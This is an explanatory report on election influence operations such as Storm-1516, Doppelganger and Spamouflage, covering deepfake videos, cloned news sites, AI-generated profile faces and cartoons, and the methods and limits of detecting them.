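# AI-Generated Images, Cloned News Sites and Repeated Messaging in Election Influence Operations

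## What an influence operation is and how its parts fit together

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion in which the organisers hide who they are or how they work. Governments run these operations, as do firms working for governments or parties. Elections attract them because the date is fixed and the contest is often close. In the best-known early case, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 US presidential race. Since then, operators (the people, firms or state bodies that run an operation) have added copied and invented news sites and, more recently, AI-generated pictures, voices and video.

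A case from the autumn of 2026 shows most of the parts of an influence operation. On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of assaulting him at school in 2012. The account used the name of a real former pupil of Talarico's. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), the real man says that he is not the person on screen, that the video is "very bad AI" and that Talarico never harmed him. By then the videos had spread widely, and the security firm Alethea counted more than 850,000 views within 24 hours. The activist outlet YAC News repeats that figure from the New York Times in *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

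The Texas account impersonated a living person. Operators also use persona accounts, which present an invented person as real. One was "Jules Vincent", supposedly a French-speaking freelance journalist with a passion for ecology. Someone checking a story can call an impersonated person, who can deny it, but has nobody to call about a persona.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the term Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, used "information operations" to mean coordinated campaigns to manipulate public debate, and Meta's formal definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour long required that purpose. The current definition, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, no longer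 requires it and covers sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. Meta applies the rule regardless of content or ideology, so a network of fake accounts that posts only true statements still breaks it.

The definition of foreign interference has also changed, from behaviour "on behalf of a foreign or government actor" to networks whose operators are in a different country from their audience. Read literally, the current definition excludes a Texan who takes a foreign government's money to run fake accounts aimed at Texans, though the wider ban still applies. A platform's label therefore does not show who paid for an operation.

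### What falls outside the definition

Campaigning can be deceptive without being covert. Seven months before the fake pupil appeared, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released an ad with a computer-generated Talarico who seems to read out and comment on his old social media posts. Talarico never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). The ad carried an "AI GENERATED" label, which critics in IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* called easy to miss. Either video might mislead a voter, but voters knew whose ad it was and could hold the party responsible, while no one publicly took responsibility for the October account.

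Most ordinary false news has no hidden operator. Someone believes a rumour and posts it under their own name, and friends pass it on. The post may do as much harm as one planted by an influence operation.

Spam run for money is harder to distinguish from an influence operation, since spammers also use fake accounts, copied pages and repeated posts. Spammers want sales or clicks, and may use a political topic only to attract attention. Spammers and influence operators also share suppliers. Three YouTube accounts that posted unrelated anti-Ukrainian and anti-NATO stories in September 2023 were all created on 30 September 2022, which suggests that the operators bought them from one seller.

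Some conduct is borderline. Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) gives two examples: a local candidate who sets up pages without disclosing who runs them, and a marketing agency that writes "astroturf" posts, which look like individuals' spontaneous views, to send people to its clients' websites. Facebook left open where the boundary should lie.

### The path of a false story

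The Texas videos followed the pattern of an earlier one, posted in October 2024 by an X account in the name of another real former pupil. It falsely accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of committing an assault in 1997. Researchers attribute the Texas and Walz videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos and invented news outlets. The fullest public account of how Storm-1516 works is a May 2025 study by VIGINUM, a French state service under the defence secretariat, SGDSN, that monitors foreign interference online. The study covers 77 stories that the operation had circulated since August 2023.

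A story starts with a fabricated witness. VIGINUM judges that for more than half of the 77 stories, the operators recruited people to record a voice-over, play a whistle-blower or act in a staged scene. The actors often hid their faces and read a script, and many had a strong accent. From about February 2024 the operators also seem to have used AI tools, which let them show a whistle-blower's face. In the Walz video the face resembled the real pupil's, perhaps because the operators had collected photographs from his social media accounts.

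Generative programs can produce text, images, audio and video whether or not the content is true. A large language model is software that developers train on a very large amount of text until it can predict which words are likely to come next. It responds to an instruction by writing a reply fragment by fragment, and it can put one article into twenty different wordings almost as easily as into one. Developers train image generators on captioned pictures. The common type starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges that fits the description. Related tools do the same for voice and video. With a few photographs or a short recording of a real person, they can produce a deepfake, a likeness that moves and speaks.

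A video on a new account with no followers reaches almost nobody and looks suspect. So a website publishes it, which makes the story look like reporting and gives others an address to cite. More than a hundred sites in a network called CopyCop carried the Walz accusation at once. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, runs the network, and VIGINUM had tied 293 sites to it by March 2025. The sites pose as local papers or news portals, some under the names of defunct newspapers, and fill their pages with real press articles that a language model has reworded. The false story appears among these articles with the video embedded.

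Operators work to make false stories look like real news. One story falsely linking Emmanuel Macron to Jeffrey Epstein appeared on a falsified news site under a real reporter's name and photograph. According to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, the operators had first created 91 fake articles under the reporter's name. The story drew more than a million views before the site went down later the same day.

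At least half of the 77 stories went through a further stage that VIGINUM calls laundering, in which a real news outlet abroad, usually in Africa or the Middle East, runs the story and later posts cite that outlet. On 29 July 2024, for example, a throwaway YouTube account posted a false story about a visit to Nigeria by Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister. The Nigerian site Daily Post ran it the next day, and from 31 July other accounts were spreading it as Nigerian news. VIGINUM has high confidence that the operators pay for such articles. One outlet, The South African, admitted taking about €620 from an intermediary for a piece claiming that Germany would admit 1.9 million Kenyan workers.

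Links between profiles and pages connect the parts of an operation. Jules Vincent's X account dated from 2018 and began to post about ecology on 15 November 2023, in sometimes clumsy French. Twelve days later, a YouTube video under the same name accused Volodymyr Zelensky and George Soros of planning to bury toxic waste in Ukraine, and linked to the X account. Anyone who followed the link found what looked like a journalist with interests and a past. An account can also be connected to an outlet. A false story about Kamala Harris first appeared on a Rumble account that shared its name with a CopyCop site, and the site published the story the same day. A bio link, which is a web address in an account's profile description, makes this kind of connection permanent. Every post by the account can then lead readers to the site, and the site makes the account appear to belong to someone with a profession.

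Then many accounts repeat the story, which makes it look popular and spreads it to people who don't follow the original sources. Some of these accounts are fake, some belong to committed supporters, and others are paid. The owner of a pro-Trump account admitted taking $100 from a go-between, who had started by paying for memes, to post a Storm-1516 video about Haitians voting illegally. In the Moldovan elections, Alliance4Europe found fan accounts for famous political figures, including Ivanka Trump, sharing the operation's articles with millions of followers. The Walz video passed five million views on X in under 24 hours, though views count displays, some of which may have been to fake accounts.

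The last step is outside the operators' control. Real users, journalists or politicians pick the story up, some because they believe it and some because it suits them. American senators and members of the House repeated Storm-1516's claim that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. The story can then spread without the operation's own accounts, which also makes it hard to stop. X removed the original Talarico posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to an Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

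Few stories go through every stage. Throwaway accounts launched 45 of the 77 stories, and at least 18 began on CopyCop's own sites or accounts. Others began with a paid influencer, which made the laundering stage largely unnecessary.

### Four signals, and why investigators want more than one

Outsiders can see the AI images, duplicated sites, bio links and repeated messages that the parts of the path leave behind, but none of these proves much alone.

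Politicians now use AI images openly. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* describes a campaign ad in which an artificial Andrew Cuomo drives a subway train and washes skyscraper windows. Duplicated text is common in news, where hundreds of sites run the same agency report, such as the Associated Press story on the Talarico video. Journalists, shopkeepers and campaign volunteers all put links in their profiles. Strangers may also post identical words because a party gave its supporters a slogan or because a news site's share button filled in the headline.

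Combining the signals helps, but it can still flag many innocent accounts. Suppose one innocent account in ten posts AI images, one in twenty links to an obscure news site and one in five repeats other people's wording. If these habits were independent, one innocent account in a thousand (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2) would show all three, or a thousand in every million. The number could be higher because the habits are not independent. A small business that hires a cheap marketing service, for example, may acquire all three at once. Investigators are persuaded when accounts that claim to have nothing to do with one another share the same picture, the same little-known site and the same sentence.

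The Texas case required different evidence to judge whether the videos were AI-generated, whether their accusation was true, and who was behind them. Lead Stories ran the videos through a commercial detector, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. A good detector should rate the Republican ad just as high, so the score can't be used to tell who was hiding their identity. The former pupil's denial established that the accusation was false. Darren Linvill of Clemson University called Storm-1516 the likely source because the accounts that spread the videos had shared its earlier material. Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, reached the same conclusion with high confidence, YAC News reported. This kind of judgement about who runs an operation, made with a stated confidence, is called attribution.

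An investigator who looked only for AI would also miss low-tech fakes. MPR News describes a companion video against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, built around a mock newscast with photographs of his former staff. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

### Why one operation has several names

Researchers see different parts of an influence operation and name what they see, so the same activity can have several names. EDMO's *Storm-1516* recounts that Clemson's team was the first to identify the operation behind the Walz video. Microsoft's analysts later named it Storm-1516, following their practice of giving "Storm" and a number to groups they have not yet fully identified. In March 2025 Microsoft gave it a permanent name, Neva Flood, but most people kept using the old one. Recorded Future, a security company,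 studied the same activity through its websites and called them CopyCop. Operators rarely announce a name of their own, so no one can settle which name is correct.

| Operation | Other names | Suspected sponsor | Main tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Project Lakhta | Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman close to the Kremlin | Persona accounts and pages posing as local citizens |
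| Spamouflage | Dragonbridge | Chinese state | Masses of fake accounts posting the same material on many platforms |
| Doppelganger | RRN | Russian state, through the firm Social Design Agency | Cloned sites of real news outlets |
| Storm-1516 | Neva Flood; for its websites, CopyCop, MAGAstan or False Façade | Russian state, with reported links to military intelligence | Staged or AI-made videos, spread through invented outlets |
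| Matryoshka | Operation Overload, Storm-1679 | Russian state or actors aligned with it | Fake news reports under the names of real media |

The names in a row are not always exact synonyms. CopyCop's sites also carry material from other Russian bodies, including an offshoot of Project Lakhta, so a false article on one of them is not necessarily Storm-1516's work. The operations also borrow from one another. In spring 2024, Doppelganger's accounts spread a Storm-1516 story claiming that Zelensky had bought a property from King Charles. VIGINUM notes that in March 2024 Storm-1516 circulated a story claiming that the US State Department was running Doppelganger.

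## AI-generated images: what they are used for and how they are detected

Operators used AI-generated faces as profile pictures years before anyone made a video like the one of Talarico's supposed pupil. They later added logos, cartoons, invented scenes and talking video characters, while continuing to use the earlier types. Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network, has used most of these.

### Profile faces

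In December 2019 Facebook removed 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that people in Vietnam and the United States ran to promote The BL, a US media company. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, linked the network to Epoch Media Group, a US media organisation. Some of the accounts had AI-generated profile photographs. Posing as Americans, they joined groups and posted The BL's material there, mostly memes and items about US politics. About 55 million accounts followed the network's pages, the vast majority of them outside the US.

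Graphika and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had early access to part of the network. They found dozens of generated faces and knew of no earlier use of such faces on that scale. In some of the groups, every administrator was a fake account.

The faces probably came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of programs trained against each other. One generates pictures, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Training continues until the second program can no longer tell the difference. From February 2019, a free website called This Person Does Not Exist showed a new GAN face every time a visitor reloaded the page.

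Before AI-generated faces were available, operators who wanted a face usually took a real person's photograph, which a reverse image search could trace to its owner. This doesn't work for a generated face because it has no owner. OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022) reports that more than two thirds of the influence operations Meta removed in 2022 used computer-generated profile pictures.

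Visitors to the website could not choose which face appeared, but diffusion generators, the common type that works from a written description, let operators choose a persona's age, clothes and surroundings. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes fake Facebook accounts that promoted a pro-Kremlin party in Moldova and used portraits showing the upper body as well as the face. It also describes more than 100 X accounts, probably the work of the Israeli marketing firm STOIC, that used diffusion-made faces of many ethnic backgrounds. Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs funded STOIC's campaign, which targeted Americans and Canadians.

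### Logos and illustrations

*Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), describes a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that Graphika named Falsos Amigos. The network, very likely based in China, republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and obscured their origin. Its operators used AI tools, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, to make logos and icons, which they copied across platforms. The code of one site still contained an image URL that appears to include part of the prompt, "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". Some of the article pictures still had CGTN's logo on them.

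With AI-generated images, an operator avoids paying a designer and gets a look that no existing outlet can recognise as stolen. Operators also use these images to attract clicks. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed in 2023, used AI-generated images with sensational titles as video thumbnails.

### Cartoons, and the Tibetan exile election

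Fact-checkers gain little by showing that AI made a cartoon, because a cartoon does not have to pass for a photograph. It can also look too harmless to argue with. Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan's 2024 Protests* (2026) reports that Tracy Weener and Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College studied AI cartoons on the social network Threads during the protests and found cute images that worked as partisan attacks. They call this "kawaii toxicity", after the Japanese word for cute.

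The clearest covert use of AI cartoons so far came in the 2026 elections of the Tibetan exile community. The Central Tibetan Administration, the government-in-exile of Tibetans who fled Chinese rule, is based in Dharamshala, India. Its voters elect a political leader, the Sikyong, and a 45-seat parliament. About 91,000 people in 27 countries registered to vote, according to Phayul's *China-linked disinformation campaign fails to disrupt Tibetan elections* (2026). The incumbent Sikyong, Penpa Tsering, is a vocal critic of Beijing. He won outright in the February preliminary round with 61.03% of the vote, according to Tibetan Review's *China linked online disinformation campaign targetted the exile Tibetan election*. The final vote for parliament followed on 26 April.

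Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) describes 103 coordinated accounts on X that posted AI-generated cartoons portraying candidates negatively. The accounts all used the same hashtags, made from the candidates' names, so voters searching for those hashtags could have seen the cartoons. On Tumblr, accounts that Graphika attributes to Spamouflage with high confidence published AI-written articles against candidates in English and Tibetan at the same time. One poster, probably also AI-generated, urged Tibetans to take part in the election, while the text beside it disparaged several candidates. Other articles and YouTube videos accused the election commission of ignoring legitimate complaints.

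The campaign also used Facebook and Instagram. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) links 90 Facebook and 13 Instagram profiles to Spamouflage, again with high confidence. The profiles most often portrayed Penpa Tsering as corrupt and power-hungry. They also called the election manipulated, drawing on real disputes within the community, and said that monks and the Dalai Lama dominated the exile government. When a real Tibetan user raised concerns that a member of parliament had falsified biographical records, many of the fake profiles shared the post and added unrelated complaints about sectarian infighting and unaccountable spending.

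Almost nobody outside the network responded. One post suggested that someone had secretly manipulated a religious ruling to damage two parliamentarians. Fake profiles shared it more than 300 times, but it drew no genuine engagement. The operators then posted in Tibetan Facebook groups, where DFRLab found only one post that seemed to have started a real discussion.

Some of the same Facebook profiles had attacked Penpa Tsering in July 2022 while praising the previous Sikyong, Lobsang Sangay. At least 35 X accounts took part in that earlier wave, which used cruder pictures. By 2026 the pictures had improved and the operation had roughly three times as many known X accounts, although the comparison is rough because two different teams counted them. There is no sign that the better pictures brought a larger audience.

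AI's main effect was most likely to lower costs. Graphika notes that such an operation would once have struggled to find illustrators and fluent translators. Few sponsors would hire a cartoonist and a Tibetan translator to reach 91,000 voters, but more may find it worthwhile when both jobs cost almost nothing.

### Invented scenes

AI-generated images of invented scenes are meant to serve as evidence, and they work best when people are already looking for it. In December 2025 a gunman shot Osman Hadi, a Bangladeshi activist who led a group formed after the 2024 uprising. Three days later, a photograph began circulating that appeared to show a political figure named Kayem sitting with the alleged gunman. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) reports that the fact-checkers at FactWatch found it was AI-generated. Such an image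 lets the operator suggest who was behind an attack before investigators can find out. It is not known who made this one.

AI-generated images can also convey a message without viewers believing they are real. After protests in Kenya in the summer of 2024, DFRLab identified an operation that posted AI pictures of young protesters with Russian flags and of same-sex couples kissing in the crowd. Like cartoons, the pictures conveyed an opinion of the protesters, and they did not seem meant to pass as real.

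*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses X's Community Notes, in which users attach corrections to misleading posts, to compare AI-generated images with older forms of visual deception. It sorted about 66,000 notes on misleading images from the years up to January 2026. Of these images, 60.2% were genuine pictures with misleading captions and 16.3% were AI-generated. The AI-generated share of the most-engaged 1% of posts each month was on average 1.56 times the AI-generated share of all the posts. The first note took a median of 11.7 hours to appear on AI-generated images, compared with 9.4 hours on miscaptioned ones. The data cover only posts that somebody noticed and corrected, so they leave out convincing fakes that nobody questioned.

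### Video personas

Spamouflage was using AI-generated news anchors by 2023, almost certainly made with a commercial video tool. Three years later, similar characters posed as ordinary voters. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the Times began tracking pro-Trump AI characters on TikTok in January 2026 and found at least 304 accounts that shared such videos. None of the accounts the Times reviewed disclosed that they used AI. Some had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts passed 500,000 views. Donald Trump reposted content from at least one of the accounts.

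The accounts reused scripts, captions and characters. A blonde woman at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all told viewers that if they supported Trump they had "just made a friend", and all three videos had the same ungrammatical caption. Some characters, including a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, appeared on different accounts. At least 13 profiles contained the same misspelt line. One character had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts on 15 January and an American one the next day.

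For the operator, a talking character does what a profile face does and also delivers the message. Its appearance is easy to change. One account changed its character's appearance six times over 37 videos, which Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University thought might be a way to target particular audiences. The posts are also cheap to make. Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed sells synthetic influencers to advertisers, estimated that each one cost $1 to $3 to generate. At that price, a daily post from each of the 304 accounts would cost $304 to $912 a day.

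Nobody has shown that these accounts were an influence operation. TikTok reviewed all 304, said it found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that they were spammers trying to collect engagement. TikTok can see login and payment records that outsiders can't, though it has a reason to prefer the less alarming answer. Researchers told the Times that the accounts might come from a content farm, a foreign operation or an experiment. Characters of this kind differ from deepfakes of famous people, such as the clips of Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats mentioned in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

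### Finding GAN faces by their eyes

StyleGAN2, a popular GAN for generating faces, was trained on photographs aligned so that every face sat in the same position. It therefore puts the eyes in almost the same place in every image. Investigators found networks of fake accounts by overlaying dozens of profile pictures, which makes the eyes line up while hair and backgrounds blur.

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned this habit into a score. Face-recognition software locates the centre of each eye. The program divides the coordinates by the picture's width and height, so that they run from 0 to 1 whatever the picture's size. It then measures how far each eye is from its usual place in GAN pictures, which the researchers had worked out by averaging 10,000 GAN faces. If d_L and d_R are the distances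 for the left and the right eye, the score is

G = (d_L + d_R) / (2√2)

Two points in a square with sides of length 1 are at most √2 apart, so dividing by 2√2 keeps the score between 0 and 1. A picture with no face, or with several, scores 1. The researchers treated scores below 0.02 as suspicious. In a square picture 400 pixels wide, this threshold allows each eye to be about 11 pixels out of place on average.

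At this threshold the score flagged every face in the reference set and 99.4% of the pictures from 1,420 fake accounts that the researchers and others had already found. But it measures only the position of the eyes, which can be the same in a real person's portrait. So Yang and colleagues used it to shorten the list, then checked the remaining pictures manually for melted-looking earrings, impossible collars and other faults.

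This test does not work on diffusion images because their faces can appear anywhere in the frame. The generators learn from pictures in which faces are large, small, off-centre or absent, and the written description can ask for a person standing by a window or walking a dog. Other visual faults are also disappearing. DFRLab lists some that remain, such as mangled fingers, uneven patterns in fabric and studio-perfect lighting, and expects them to become subtler. A checklist of visual faults therefore goes out of date quickly, and a picture that passes it may still have been made by a newer generator.

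### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier on thousands of pictures labelled real or fake, without specifying in advance which faults to look for. It learns to separate them, often by fine textures or relations between neighbouring pixels that people can't see. For a new picture it returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and most users treat anything above 0.5 as fake.

In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues built a detector for AI-generated profile pictures on Twitter, now X. They first tried existing detectors, which failed because Twitter heavily processes every uploaded picture. So they uploaded 10,000 faces from This Person Does Not Exist and 10,000 real portraits to the platform, downloaded them again and trained a classifier on most of the results. They also added profile pictures from accounts with very large followings,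 assuming these pictures were real. When they ran the classifier on 14,989,385 profile pictures from March 2023, it flagged 7,723 (0.052%) as AI-generated. They estimate that it missed about 3% of the AI-generated faces and that 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real.

Those error rates are excellent, but they depend on how narrow the task was, since the classifier looked for only one kind of picture, from one generator, on one platform. Many of the accounts it found posted about giveaways, cryptocurrency or pornography, and others about the war in Ukraine or elections, so an AI-generated face was more often a sign of a fake person than of a political operator.

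Images from current generators are much harder to detect. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors, exactly as their developers had released them, on 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and an equal number of real images. Most scored close to 50%, about the same as random guessing. One of them, AIDE, labelled nearly every image as real, so it correctly identified 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the fakes.

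The researchers then retrained the detectors on 5% of the new images and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 88.5%, and their own detector scored highest. So the newest images contain traces that software can learn. But the retrained detectors had seen examples from all 26 generators, and an investigator may have an image from a generator that the detector wasn't trained on.

Test images taken straight from a generator are also cleaner than those voters see. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated, mostly alongside claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People had cropped, compressed and screenshotted many of the fakes. Some were small edits to real photographs. In one, submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been removed, someone had erased two parked vehicles.

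| Type of detector | Share of AI images caught | Share of real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors (average) | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six language models trained for image forensics (average) | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best single model | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The top row means that a fact-checker can conclude very little from a visual detector's result. If the other evidence leaves a 50% chance that a picture is fake, a flag from an average visual detector raises that chance to about 70%, while a pass lowers it only to 45%.

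The general-purpose models do better partly because they use knowledge about the world. The Chinese model Kimi K3 flagged an image of the Hollywood sign on fire, with the explanation that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same image as real because the light and terrain looked right. The text around an image also affects detection. For 126 images, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a crop showing only the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61.9% of the fakes in the posts and 34.1% in the crops, presumably because captions and platform marks helped identify some of them. These models can be useful, but their verdicts may depend on recognising a known hoax, which would not help with a new fake about an obscure local candidate.

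Chrysidis and colleagues tested specialised detectors and general models on pictures from Community Notes and found that performance fell steadily as generators improved. They also noticed that note writers increasingly cite chatbot replies as evidence, most often from X's Grok.

### Watermarks and signed records

A classifier guesses from the picture alone. Companies that run generators can instead mark their output when they make it, and two methods dominate.

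Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark. One program slightly changes the pixels of a generated picture in a pattern that viewers do not notice, and a second program, trained together with the first, checks for the pattern. Because the mark is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. Heavy editing or passing the picture through another generator can weaken the mark until the second program no longer detects it.

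C2PA is a technical standard from a coalition of companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. The camera or generator attaches a record to the file, listing the tool that made the picture and any later changes, along with a fingerprint of the image. It then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record. Because the record is stored separately from the pixels, it is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms and messaging apps drop such records when they re-encode an upload.

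A missing mark is almost no evidence of whether a picture is AI-generated. The picture may be a real photograph, it may have lost its mark as it circulated, or it may come from a generator that adds none. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the marking out. A mark that is present is more informative. For one picture of an arrival at a hospital, in the collection of Yu and colleagues, the post disclosed AI enhancement and a published investigation had found a watermark. Such findings show that AI processed the picture, but they don't settle whether the scene took place.

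Careless operators sometimes leave marks that anyone can see. The fake Moldovan profiles still had DALL-E's visible watermark in the corner of each portrait.

### One picture on many accounts

Investigators can often look for who else has used a picture without first determining whether AI made it. They can find reuse by fingerprinting pictures. One common method shrinks a picture to a grid of grey squares, 9 across and 8 down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no values. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes few of these values, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half of them. A program can compare millions of fingerprints very quickly, and the method works whatever generator or camera the pictures came from.

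In the Tibetan case, this kind of overlap connected the platforms. DFRLab found Facebook profiles and X accounts posting the same AI-generated image about the Philippines, a country the network's accounts had switched their focus to. Near-identical pictures also connect accounts. In the STOIC network, one AI-generated man appeared on several accounts with slight changes. The researchers suspect the pictures came from Midjourney, which produces four at a time, so when they found fewer than four versions of a character, they reasoned that the rest might be on accounts they hadn't yet discovered. On X, accounts promoting the president of the 2023 COP28 climate summit had portraits so similar in composition, down to the landmarks and the mugs, that a shared prompt seemed likely.

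A meme, stock photograph or party graphic shared by several accounts is weak evidence of coordination. The evidence is much stronger when each account presents the same face as its owner's. Image fingerprinting also misses a character who reappears in a new pose, and as images become cheaper to produce, operators have less reason to reuse them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When platforms or researchers scan every profile for AI-generated faces, most of the profiles a detector flags can be false alarms, because such faces are rare. Suppose that 400 of 1,000,000 profiles have AI faces, a share within the range that Yang and colleagues estimated for Twitter in 2023. A detector that catches 95% of AI faces and wrongly flags 1% of real pictures would find 380 of the 400, but it would also flag 9,996 of the other 999,600 profiles. Under 4% of its 10,376 flags would be correct.

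In general, if p is the share of AI faces among all the pictures, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of real pictures that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on f. In the example, raising r from 95% to 100% would add 20 correct flags but remove none of the 9,996 incorrect ones.

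When Yang and colleagues applied their eye score to 254,275 randomly sampled Twitter users, it flagged 1,181. Two of the researchers examined each flagged profile and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be GAN faces, or 113 including those rated only likely. So about 5% to 10% of the flags were right, even though the method misses almost none of the faces it is designed to find. The narrow classifier that Ricker and colleagues trained avoided this high share of false flags because it made only about seven mistakes per million pictures.

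No general detector of current images comes close to that. If the average visual detector in the 2026 test had the same error rates on profile pictures as on news images, it would find 110 of the 400 AI faces and wrongly flag about 116,000 people, so fewer than one in a thousand flags would be correct.

Detectors are more useful when many of the accounts being tested have AI faces. If 200 accounts have all posted the same odd sentence within an hour, and half of them have AI faces, a detector that catches 95% of AI faces and wrongly flags 1% of real ones would flag 95 accounts correctly and one by mistake. Investigators therefore do better to find a suspicious group first, by its wording, timing or links, and then test its pictures. Even then, a flag shows only that a picture is artificial, and many people use artificial pictures openly.

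### Open use of AI pictures in politics

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people who make AI-generated images and people who work to counter them. They held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, around the 2024 elections in both places. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, researchers, officials and others who work against manipulation. Those in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers. In both places, the people working against manipulation had expected many deceptive fakes but saw relatively few.

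The study sorts AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the picture flatters or attacks.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake": a cloned voice of the candidate sings | "Auth fake": the candidate approves a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Hostile | "Deep roast": a filter turns the user's face into an angry, scolding candidate | "Deepfake": an altered speech includes controversial statements |

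Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real. He said viewers who understood the story didn't care. A recognisable cartoon also reduced the risk of a defamation case. Balram Vishwakarma, who had built a marketing business on a popular Instagram page, also had a reputation to protect, and said he would lose work if people found him doing something shady.

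These restraints work on people with a reputation to protect. Daepp and colleagues note that anonymous accounts and foreign operators have little to fear from the law or from damage to their reputation. Operators of covert networks also rarely give interviews, so the study is better evidence about people who campaign openly than about those who run networks like Spamouflage.

The table's two columns also don't separate honest campaigns from covert ones. The Tibetan cartoons were hostile and plainly drawn, which puts them with the deep roasts, but the accounts that posted them were fake. A platform rule on labelling AI would barely affect them. Meta, for example, told the Times that it requires users to disclose AI in photorealistic content, which excludes cartoons. Conversely, a politician who has a real speech dubbed into five languages hides the AI but deceives nobody about who is speaking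 or what they want.

The interviews suggest that covert operators gained more from using AI to write and translate text, which image detectors do not examine, than from using it to make images. Indian creators used ChatGPT to vary the wording of posts so that neither people nor software would recognise them as paid. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters into traditional ones had long helped defenders spot foreign accounts, but AI now makes fewer of these mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, grew suspicious of some accounts because they argued fluently in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum and in English about the United States at the same time, faster than real Taiwanese people could have translated.

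## Cloned news sites and invented outlets

A false story meant to pass as journalism needs a web page that others can cite. Operators get one in three ways. A cloned site copies a real outlet's site and publishes it under a look-alike address. An invented outlet poses as a news organisation that does not exist. A mass republisher is a group of sites that copies state propaganda into many languages and adds little of its own. A cloned site is easier to close than an invented outlet because the real newspaper owns the name and can complain.

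### How Doppelganger cloned newspapers

In the summer of 2022, Germans who followed certain links on Facebook reached pages that looked like Bild, Der Spiegel or the news portal T-Online but carried false articles about Ukraine and the cost of sanctions. T-Online's journalists exposed part of the network in late August. A month later the research organisation EU DisinfoLab published a fuller account, *Doppelganger*, which gave the operation its name. In it, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) counted more than 50 domain names that the operators had bought since May to imitate 17 news outlets and agencies, including the Guardian and Italy's ANSA. They found about 80 false items on these domains. The operators may have already used the domains where they found none, or been keeping them in reserve.

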